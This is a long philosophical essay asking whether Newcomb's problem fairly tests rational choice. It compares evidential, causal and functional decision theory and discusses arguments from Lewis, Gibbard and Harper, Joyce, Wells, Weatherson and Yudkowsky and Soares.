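# Is Newcomb's Problem a Fair Test of Rational Decision-Making?

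## Newcomb's problem and the question of a fair test

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about rational choice in which people who choose one of two options usually end up rich, unlike those who choose the other. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, and part of their disagreement is over whether the money is evidence for either answer. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick's 1969 essay on the problem started a large literature.

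A chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is called two-boxing. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and leaving it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The chooser knows all this, and she knows that nothing she does now can change what is in the box. Tossing a coin won't help her, because a predictor who foresees a random choice leaves the box empty. Nozick stated this rule in comments that appeared in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*.

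There are four possible results, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* tabulates in this way:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing (box full) | Predictor forecast two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The evidential and causal sums

Decision theorists usually rank options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The calculations here use dollars as a direct measure of what the chooser wants. The two long-established theories both use this method but disagree about which probabilities to use.

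Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The probabilities that matter are therefore conditional on your choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the box is 99% likely to be full given that you take one box, and 1% likely given that you take both.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
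- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work through the same case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one place they give the first figure as $999,000, a misprint for the $990,000 they give a little later.

The predictor could be far less accurate than that, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher evidential value at any accuracy above 50.05%. Many readers of Gardner's column worked out this threshold for themselves.

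Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects you expect to be best. The box is already full or empty, and taking or leaving the $1,000 doesn't change that, so the chance *p* that the box is full must be the same in both sums.

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need to know how good the predictor is. She expects to leave with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes, so she isn't trying to outwit anyone, as Nozick stressed in his 1974 comments.

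She can reach the same conclusion without probabilities, by the dominance argument. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. The box is already either full or empty, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see inside but cannot signal to the chooser. Whatever the friend sees, she will presumably hope that the chooser takes both boxes.

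One-boxers can reply that dominance depends on how you draw the table. If the columns are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", instead of "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and nothing. Neither act is better in both columns. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set the two tables side by side and point out that they represent the same problem. In his original essay, Nozick considered and rejected one rule for choosing between them, which allows dominance reasoning only when your act has no bearing on how probable each column is. That rule would disqualify the full-or-empty table, since a full box is more probable if you one-box. Nozick thought the relevant question was whether the act influences which column is actual, and in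 Newcomb's problem it doesn't.

Some two-boxers defend their choice without relying on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and defend two-boxing with a different principle, which ties rational choice to getting the most actual value.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) of 2010. FDT is the view that you should choose the best output for your decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators, which give the same answer to the same sum though neither affects the other. When an FDT chooser asks what would happen if she two-boxed, she imagines the prediction changing along with her act,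 because both depend on the same procedure. She therefore expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, and takes one box. FDT requires reasoning about what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do that.

### The chewing-gum case

It is tempting to settle all this by looking at who goes home with the money. A medical example from Yudkowsky gives a reason for caution. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks the deaths down accordingly:

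| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. The gene causes both the habit and the disease, so chewers die more often because more of them have the gene. Suppose that 99% of chewers carry it and only 1% of abstainers do. Then about 88% of chewers die and about 12% of abstainers, even though gum improved every chewer's chances. (The first study's figures don't quite fit the table, since no mix of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but nothing turns on this.)

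A causal decision theorist chews, because chewing can't change her genes and the gum helps whichever genes she has. On the simple form of EDT, she should not chew, because deciding to chew is evidence that she has the bad genes. That looks like a mistake. Nozick's own example was a man who would rather be an academic but becomes a baseball player, because a scholarly temperament goes with an inherited fatal disease and he doesn't want evidence that he has it. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild". Some evidentialists answer with the "tickle defence": a person who notices her own craving already has the evidence about her genes, and acting on the craving adds nothing to it. But its proponents think the same defence leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so it is not much use to a one-boxer. FDT choosers also chew, because a gene does not model anyone's decision procedure.

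The same puzzle goes by other names. In the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky preferred a version about chewing gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and readers' knowledge of that can interfere with the logic. In Solomon's problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, uncharismatic kings tend both to send for other men's wives and to lose their thrones, though sending for the wives does not cause them to lose their thrones.

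Causal decision theorists say that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the smoking problem, and the payoffs match. Schmidtz and Wright write M for the value of escaping cancer and K for the pleasure of smoking. If the person is not going to get cancer, abstaining is worth M and smoking is worth M + K. If the person is, abstaining is worth nothing and smoking is worth K. Setting M to a million and K to a thousand gives Newcomb's table. In each problem, something already settled determines whether the chooser gets the large prize, and the chooser decides only whether to take the small one. Declining the small prize is evidence of getting the large one but does not cause it.

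Nozick challenged one-boxers to say what makes it right to pass up the small prize in Newcomb's problem but wrong in the medical case. He added that even if they cannot name a difference, two-boxers still have to explain why the medical case seems clear and Newcomb's problem does not.

Yudkowsky suggests that Newcomb's problem differs from the gum problem in whether committing in advance would help. A causal decision theorist would bind herself to one-box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, because the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because that wouldn't change her genes. So the two situations differ from a causal decision theorist's own point of view. It is less clear whether the difference still matters once the predictor has left, and two-boxers can accept all of this about the early commitment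 but deny that it bears on the later choice.

### When earnings measure good choosing

The payoffs in Newcomb's problem can be set out in a table much like the mortality table. Suppose there are 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers, and the predictor is right about 99 people in each group.

| | Box was full | Box was empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 people with $1,000,000 each | 1 person with $0 | $990,000 |
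| 100 two-boxers | 1 person with $1,001,000 | 99 people with $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers earn far more on average, but two-boxers do better than one-boxers whose box is in the same state, whether full or empty. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote in to Gardner's column, objected at the time that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups when they should compare what each choice would pay a given individual.

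A gap in earnings does not by itself show who chose well. People who avoid gum outlive people who chew it, but this does not show that they made a better choice about gum. Results can still be evidence of good choices when people have the same opportunities. If two investors start with the same sum in the same market and one keeps ending up richer, that is decent evidence that the richer one chose better. The inference is unreliable when one group had better opportunities for reasons unconnected with how well its members choose.

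In an extreme case, an eccentric might give a million dollars to everyone who believes in EDT and nothing to anyone else, then let them all choose between the boxes however they like. The evidentialists will be rich, but they would have been just as rich had they chosen differently, so we can't judge from their wealth whether they chose well. Another eccentric could reward believers in CDT in the same way.

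The question is whether Newcomb's problem is a contest of that kind. One-boxers ask why two-boxers, if they are so rational, are not rich (the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument), and two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the test is fair because the predictor responds to what people choose, not to how they reason. The two sides can agree on every number in the tables above and still disagree about whether a full box is one of the chooser's circumstances, like her genes, or something to credit to her choice.

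Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In the most recent poll of the profession by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, 31.19% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to its 2020 *Survey Results*. Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks the data down by field, reports a stronger preference among decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, though only 48 of them responded. Among the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* received from readers in the 1970s, 89 were for one box and 37 for two. None of these figures measure opinion on whether the test is fair. But anyone who knows the payoffs and still takes both boxes has to deny that the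 winnings measure rationality here, so most of the specialists need to explain why one-boxers end up with more money.

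## Why two-boxers say the predictor rewards irrationality

The standard two-boxing explanation comes from Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They accept that one-boxers end up richer, but argue that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". If one-boxing is irrational, a predictor who fills the box for people he expects to one-box will make irrational people rich, so two-boxers should expect one-boxers to be rich. One-boxers would win the same amount if one-boxing were rational, so two-boxers don't think the winnings can settle whether it is.

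David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, gave this reply more fully in *'Why Ain'cha Rich?'* (1981). One-boxers think the choice was between a million and a thousand, and that two-boxers foolishly picked the thousand. Lewis answered that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". There was no million when they chose, so they could only leave with $1,000 or with nothing. One-boxers had no choice about the million either, since it was already in the box, and they turned down another $1,000.

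Lewis also changed one word of Gibbard and Harper's moral, saying that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality. "Rewards" suggests that the irrational choice brings about the payment, but the money is in place before anyone chooses. Lewis thought the two sides are moved by different "if" sentences, both of which can be true of the same person. A one-boxer thinks "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while a two-boxer thinks that if she took only one box, she would be $1,000 poorer than she will be after taking both.

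### The predictor who changes sides

Lewis next asked whether one-boxers have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. He would have liked them to, because then everyone could agree on it, whatever the right theory of rationality turns out to be. The obvious way to show that they must is to build a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which following EDT leaves people poor, but Lewis found that this can't be done.

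Suppose the predictor changes his policy and leaves a million only if he predicts that the chooser will do whatever is irrational according to evidential decision theory (EDT). If neither choice is irrational, he leaves nothing. He announces this policy, and the chooser is convinced, or nearly convinced, that he has predicted her correctly.

An evidentialist compares the chance of a million given that she takes one box with the chance given that she takes both. One-boxing means giving up $1,000, a thousandth of a million, so it is worthwhile for her only if the first chance is higher than the second by more than 0.001.

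| Chance of a million given one-boxing, minus chance given two-boxing | Irrational choice according to EDT | What the chooser should then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.001 | One-boxing | A million almost certainly if she one-boxes, almost certainly not if she two-boxes |
| Exactly 0.001 | Neither | No million either way |
| More than 0.001 | Two-boxing | A million almost certainly if she two-boxes, almost certainly not if she one-boxes |

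The last column contradicts the first in every row. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. But then one-boxers almost certainly get a million, which easily justifies giving up $1,000, so one-boxing isn't irrational. If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxers get the million as well as the $1,000, so evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing. In the middle case, the predictor never leaves a million, so there is no gap of 0.001 to produce the tie.

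When Lewis presented the argument, someone suggested that an evidentialist could avoid the contradiction in the first row. She might be sure that she will do the rational thing, infer that the predictor has left her nothing, and take both boxes for the $1,000. Since she is certain that she won't one-box, the chance of a million given one-boxing is undefined, and the contradiction doesn't arise. Lewis replied that a person who is certain what she will do has nothing left to decide. If she is still deliberating, she isn't certain, and the contradiction remains.

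Yudkowsky discusses the reply to the taunt that a two-boxer can just as easily postulate a predictor who punishes the one-boxer's theory. Lewis's proof rules out the most natural version of such a predictor. A predictor could still penalize evidentialists by keeping his policy secret, but two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know the policy and still end up with less money, as Lewis admitted. He could also fine people for believing in EDT, but that would be no better a test than the eccentric's gift to believers.

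None of this supports one-boxing. An evidentialist avoids the trap because announcing a large prize for a choice is enough to make her favour it, even when she can no longer affect whether the prize is there. Two-boxers think this is her mistake. Lewis called the result a standoff because both sides can consistently go on disagreeing about whether the one-boxers' money proves anything.

### Rachel and Irene

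One might still expect a two-boxer to envy the people who found a million. The philosopher James Joyce discussed this in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), in a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes at length. In Joyce's version, a psychologist puts a million dollars in a person's bank account if he predicts that she will refuse $1,000, and then offers her the $1,000. Irene refuses the offer and has the million, while Rachel accepts and gets only the $1,000.

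Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel says she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. She and the psychologist both knew this, so she had good reason to think her account was empty and $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel can say yes, and should, even as a causal decision theorist. A no would be hard to believe given how much money being the other type cost her. Irene takes the yes as an admission that accepting the $1,000 was a mistake. Joyce disagrees, because Rachel can wish for Irene's options without approving of Irene's choice. If Rachel had Irene's bank account, she would still take the $1,000.

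Joyce allows that the wish could give Rachel a reason to change her type before the prediction, just as a causal decision theorist would commit herself early if she could. But he denies that it gives her a reason to refuse the money afterwards.

I think it is fair to say on Rachel's behalf that people often envy someone's circumstances and deplore what she does with them.

This case is unusual because Irene's circumstances go almost exclusively to people who will do what she does. Rachel is wishing for both a full account and the habit of accepting the $1,000, a combination the psychologist nearly always prevents.

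### The million in plain view

Gibbard and Harper's second argument was meant to show one-boxers that their own taunt applies to them. In this version, now known as the transparent Newcomb problem, the subject finds out what is in the million-dollar box before deciding whether to take the extra $1,000. In their example, a million people have played. Ten thousand of them found a million dollars, and only 100 of those took the $1,000 as well. The others left it, explaining that if they were the sort of people who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Most players found nothing and took the $1,000.

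Evidentialists do badly when they can see what is in the boxes before choosing. A person who has seen the million knows that she has it whether or not she takes the $1,000, so taking the $1,000 is better news than leaving it. She would take it, as a causal decision theorist would, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty for both of them. So nearly all the millionaires acted irrationally by the standards of both EDT and CDT, and everyone could have known this before the game began. If being poor is a sign of irrationality, evidentialists are irrational too. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, similarly argues that the money evidentialists win in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise.

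Gibbard and Harper's case is consistent with Lewis's impossibility proof, because the proof concerns a chooser who, when she chooses, still expects the prediction to match whatever she does. Someone looking at a million dollars no longer expects that. For her the chance of a million is 1 whichever way she chooses, so the difference between the two chances is zero, below the 0.001 that would justify leaving the $1,000.

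Ian Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a game in which an evidentialist can look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen that and left the opaque box empty. An evidentialist who expects this would rather not look, and if the predictor is right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid it.

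Evidentialists have an answer to the transparent case. In *Riches and Rationality*, J. Dmitri Gallow gives this answer to Erica, a one-boxer arguing with a two-boxer called Chloe. Erica says the taunt only works between people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. A man who can see his million has different evidence from a woman who can see that her box is empty, so his greater wealth doesn't show that she chose irrationally. Erica and Chloe had the same evidence in the original problem, so Erica thinks the comparison between them is fair.

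Yudkowsky replies differently, arguing that calling the millionaires' choice absurd presupposes the theory under test. A theory on which a rational person would take the $1,000 can't be used to settle whether she would. Evidentialists can't give this reply, because they agree that the millionaires should have taken the $1,000. Followers of FDT can, because they leave the $1,000 and collect the million, so they see Gibbard and Harper's example as one more case in which the better choosers end up rich. But they then have to defend leaving $1,000 that is there for the taking when the million is already safe, which plenty of people find absurd without having any theory of rational choice.

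### Equal starting points

Rachel's complaint was that she and Irene had different options. Wells turns this into a general condition on the "Why ain'cha rich?" taunt. He first sets aside a weak version of the taunt, on which choosing rationally just means getting the highest expected return. Expected return in this sense is what EDT tells people to maximise, so the argument assumes its conclusion. On a better version, the best explanation of why one-boxers are richer is that they choose more rationally.

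Wells imagines a game with the same boxes in which an observer fills the opaque box for anyone he judges to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and gets rich. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes and gets about $1,000 each time. Blue's wealth doesn't show that he chooses well, since he gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box. Now suppose that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells says that this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's.

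One-boxers can point out that the choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about the neural property, while Green's choice in the blue-eyes game gives him no evidence about his eye colour because he already knows it. Wells himself notes that an evidentialist would two-box in the blue-eyes game. The two sides already disagree about whether such evidence matters to what you should do, so the comparison is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

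Wells's more ambitious aim is to find a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and evidentialists still do worse. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A predictor who has forecast which you will do then sets a light:

| | Predictor expects you to take it free | Predictor expects you to buy it |
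|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | Coin toss decides |
| Box holds the invoice | Coin toss decides | Light off |

You can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidentialist sees the light on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and the table then leaves only the cheque, for a sure gain of $3,000. If she takes it free, a one-in-three chance of the invoice lowers her expected gain to about $2,667, so she buys. She also buys if the light is off, because she then expects to lose about $3,667 by buying and is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box free. Before looking, however, she knows that buying loses $2,000 on average and taking the box free gains $1,000. So she pays the $2,000 fee to stop herself from looking, takes the box free, and loses $1,000 a month on average. A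 causal decision theorist looks, takes the box free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 a month on average.

The coin fills the box before the predictor does anything, so Wells says nobody starts with an advantage. His game doesn't conflict with Lewis's proof, because the predictor isn't leaving a large prize for any one choice. An evidentialist might object that she loses money only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box without paying. Wells answers that the causal decision theorist can't commit in advance either, yet does fine.

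In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has found such a game. He argues that the example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causal decision theorists in each. He also offers a case in which causal decision theorists have the same opportunities as evidentialists but end up poorer. Weatherson (2024) summarises the main complaint in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* At the first stage of Wells's game, each player knows which theory she will follow at the second. The two players therefore have different evidence about what will happen, so they don't face equivalent situations.

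Weatherson thinks this proves too much. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer believes that her opaque box is empty and the one-boxer believes that hers is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the taunt fails even in the case it was made for. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it is also a problem for Erica, who needs the two players to have the same evidence.

Weatherson also has a game that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted her strategy then tries to guess the coin. Her largest prize by far, 400 units, comes when the coin lands heads, she says "Up" and the demon guesses wrong. An evidentialist says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and she averages 42 units. Followers of a version of CDT that Gallow defends always say "Up", so the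 demon has to guess at random, and they average 127. The players differ only in what they do after tails, when they have the same beliefs about the game. Yet if the 400-unit prize were less than 60, evidentialists would average more, even though that prize is only available after heads. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the taunt, not that EDT is false, and he leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can use it.

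### Wealth created and wealth held

Gallow's Chloe also wants equal opportunities at first. She proposes comparing herself with Erica over a long run of games in which the boxes are full equally often for both. But the predictor would then have to be bad at predicting one of them. If Erica kept one-boxing through a run in which nine boxes in ten were empty, he would be wrong about her nine times in ten. With equal opportunities, the game would no longer have the reliable predictor that Newcomb's problem requires.

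So Chloe gives up on equal opportunities and instead compares what a person's choice earned with what the other choice would have earned with the same money in the boxes. By this measure two-boxing earns $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000, however rich the one-boxer is. Chloe compares Erica to an heir, whose fortune doesn't show that he invests wisely. She also imagines that the predictor pays the million into Erica's bank account the day before. Leaving the $1,000 behind would then add nothing to Erica's fortune, and Chloe can't see why leaving it should count as earning a million when the million is in a box instead.

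Chloe has to accept an odd result in another game. One envelope always holds $20. A second holds $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the player to take the first, and is empty otherwise. Erica takes the sure $20, while Chloe takes the second envelope and averages $10. Chloe replies that she passed up only $10 on average, because she could have had the $20. Erica passed up $70 on average, because the envelope she left was worth an average of $90. Erica finds this defense silly because she ends up with twice as much money on average.

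Chloe's measure gives causal decision theorists a link between rationality and riches that they would otherwise lack. But it holds the contents of the boxes fixed while imagining a different choice, and one-boxers have no reason to accept that as the right way to assign credit. Erica grants that leaving the $1,000 didn't cause the million to be there, but she says that it was evidence of the million and that this is enough for her to take the credit. Chloe replies that she finds this hard to understand.

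## Why Yudkowsky and Soares say the problem is fair

Chloe and Erica disagree about whether a chooser deserves credit for money that her choice did not cause. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky starts by asking, more generally, which problems can count against an agent who does badly in them.

### Paying for choices and paying for algorithms

Yudkowsky accepts that someone can rig a problem to reward a particular algorithm, meaning the procedure by which an agent reaches a choice. For example, a predictor could give a million dollars to everyone who chooses by taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to anyone else. The alphabetical choosers would get rich, but that wouldn't show that their method is a good one, because another person could pick the same option for a better reason and get nothing.

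A problem is algorithm-invariant if any two agents who make the same choice get the same payoff, however they reached that choice. The alphabetical prize fails this test. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor moves before the agent acts, so it responds to what Yudkowsky calls the agent's decision-type rather than to the act itself. An agent's decision-type is the choice the agent would make in a given decision, whatever the reasoning behind it. An evidentialist and an alphabetical chooser who would both take one box have the same decision-type in Newcomb's problem.

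Yudkowsky distinguishes two classes of problem. In an action-determined problem, the agent affects the payoffs only through acts it has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, the agent affects them only through its decision-type, so predictions of its choice may count too. The second class includes the first, because an agent's decision-type settles what it does. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, since whether the chooser gets the $1,000 depends on what she does, and whether the million is in the box depends on what she was going to do. He argues that the problem is fair because the payoffs in a decision-determined problem, like those in an action-determined one, don't depend on how the agent reasons.

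Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, writing that "Newcomb's problem doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They use the alphabetical rule to make their case. A reward for irrationality is a good explanation of why that rule wins its one prize, because the rule is known to do badly almost everywhere else. They think two-boxers can't explain FDT's success in the same way, because whether one-boxing is irrational is the point in dispute.

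Two-boxers also call one-boxing irrational for a separate reason, that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every theory has its own version of this dominance argument, depending on what you hold fixed while you imagine a different choice. Causal decision theorists hold the prediction fixed, while FDT choosers hold fixed the match between the prediction and the choice, so they would lose money by switching to two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't accept dominance as a neutral way to choose between the theories, and they prefer to compare how much money people earn by following each one.

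### Four choosers and three predictors

Suppose the predictors below never make a mistake, and everyone knows the rule each one follows. The options are called "one box" and "two boxes", so someone who chooses alphabetically takes one box. The second predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who follows CDT and fills it for everyone else, whatever they choose. The third follows the rule in the first note to Nozick's 1969 essay, which leaves the box empty for anyone who decides at random. A chooser who tosses a coin shows the effect of that rule, assuming the predictor can also foresee how the coin will land.

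| | Standard predictor | Predictor who punishes CDT | Nozick's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | Takes two: $1,000 | Takes two: $1,000 | Takes two: $1,000 |
| FDT agent | Takes one: $1,000,000 | Takes two: $1,001,000 | Takes one: $1,000,000 |
| Alphabetical agent | Takes one: $1,000,000 | Takes one: $1,000,000 | Takes one: $1,000,000 |
| Coin-tosser, heads | Takes one: $1,000,000 | Takes one: $1,000,000 | Takes one: $0 |
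| Coin-tosser, tails | Takes two: $1,000 | Takes two: $1,001,000 | Takes two: $1,000 |
| Fair? | Yes | No | No |

The standard predictor pays everyone who takes one box the same amount, including the alphabetical agent, who has no good reason for taking it. The second predictor pays the CDT agent $1,000 and the FDT agent $1,001,000 for the same choice, taking both boxes. The FDT agent takes both because her box will be full whatever she decides. Nozick's predictor gives nothing to a one-boxer who decided by tossing a coin and a million dollars to a one-boxer who didn't, so Nozick's original version of the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky's standard.

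Two-boxers also object to Nozick's rule. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT and calls the rule "an unmotivated restriction", comparing it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. But he also shows that dropping the rule creates a problem if the predictor can't foresee how a player's randomising will turn out. Suppose half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that her box is full before she uses her randomising device.

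The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a repair, which Neal describes. If the predictor expects you to take one box with probability *p*, he fills the box with probability *p*. EDT then recommends setting *p* at 1 and CDT at 0, so the theories still disagree. The payoffs now depend on the agent's chances of choosing each option, which can reasonably count as part of a decision-type. Another repair would be to treat tossing a coin as a third option. Nozick's predictor would then just be paying badly for that option, and the problem would be fair. The fairness of his version therefore depends on whether tossing a coin is a choice or a way of making one. This doesn't affect the main dispute, because neither CDT nor FDT recommends tossing a coin in Newcomb's problem.

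### Why the record of payoffs is not enough

Judging fairness from the results in the table can also be misleading. Suppose the second predictor follows the standard rule for everyone except causal decision theorists, whose opaque box he always leaves empty. The CDT, FDT and alphabetical agents would all win what the standard predictor pays them. The results would differ only if a causal decision theorist took one box.

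Yudkowsky uses vaccines to argue that it matters how a choice affects the outcome, as well as how people who made that choice fared. Suppose everyone who accepted a vaccine in an epidemic survived and everyone who refused it died. If the vaccine works, anyone still deciding should take it. But the doses might have been salt water, and the survivors might have had a gene that protected them from the disease and also made them less afraid of needles. In that case, taking the vaccine would help no one. The survival figures are the same either way, so a person deciding whether to take the vaccine needs to know whether the vaccine or the gene protected the survivors.

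The same question arises about predictors. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra is right about 99% of contestants. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal points out that the student could have predicted this, because she knew how philosophy students usually choose. Despite its accuracy, Cassandra's method is also unfair by Yudkowsky's standard, because she would have left the opaque box empty even if the student were an exception who takes only that box.

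Neal thinks a realistic predictor could sort people into categories and predict well enough for the two theories to disagree, provided the players didn't know how their own category tended to choose. He argues these players should take both boxes. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate each player's thoughts. A player couldn't then tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would cause the box to be full or empty. So he thinks CDT itself recommends taking one box in that case.

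Yudkowsky and Soares have a predictor of the second sort in mind, or something close to it. They stipulate that the predictor "builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about her behavior". Their claim that the test is fair depends on this stipulation, so it doesn't extend to every predictor with a good record.

### Gloria

After defining decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who does best on all of them. He defines her by her results and leaves open how she achieves them. His own procedure for making such choices, TDT, comes much later in the paper.

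In action-determined problems, Gloria does as well as any causal decision theorist, because the best decision-type is the one that leads to the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box and nearly always finds a million dollars in it. Unlike a causal decision theorist, she doesn't need to bind herself in advance, because she already makes the choice she would have bound herself to make.

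Yudkowsky takes this to show that Gloria has a disposition worth wanting, and that causal decision theorists should want it too if they can get it before the prediction. He does not claim that it proves her rational. It leaves open whether her choice is rational once the boxes are in front of her. A two-boxer can agree that Gloria's disposition is enviable and still say, as Joyce's Rachel says of Irene, that she throws away $1,000.

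Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT), because its followers get more of what they want. They argue that it would be strange if a loving parent ought to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality. But a parent could be just as pleased to hear that her daughter had some foolish habit that a rich eccentric pays for. The argument gives two-boxers another reason to admit that FDT can be a profitable theory to follow, which they have mostly admitted already. It has more force against someone who thinks that a theory of rational choice should recommend itself to the people who use it.

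### Parfit's hitchhiker

A critic might object to rewarding dispositions at all. A decision is meant to select an act, and acts matter because of what they bring about. If someone pays you for being disposed to decide in a certain way, the payment is an extraneous effect of your disposition and has nothing to do with how well you select acts. On this view, decision-determined problems test the wrong thing even if they are algorithm-invariant.

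Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is selfish and very good at telling whether people mean what they say. Rescuing her would cost him $20. She can promise him $100, but she can pay only after they reach town, where nobody can make her do so. He gains $80 if she pays and loses $20 if she doesn't, so the trip is worthwhile for him only if he thinks the chance of payment is above 20%.

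A causal decision theorist won't pay once she is safe in town, because she has nothing to gain by it. An evidentialist won't pay either, since she already knows she has survived and losing $100 would only be bad news. The driver can tell that neither will pay, so he leaves them in the desert. He rescues Gloria, who pays him.

This driver has no interest in rewarding irrationality. He doesn't care what theory his passengers hold, and he would rescue a causal decision theorist who was going to pay. The case therefore shows that ordinary self-interest, and not only the whim of an eccentric invented by a philosopher, can lead someone to make outcomes depend on how people are disposed to choose. It doesn't show that paying is rational, because a selfish driver can make $80 from an irrational passenger as easily as from a rational one.

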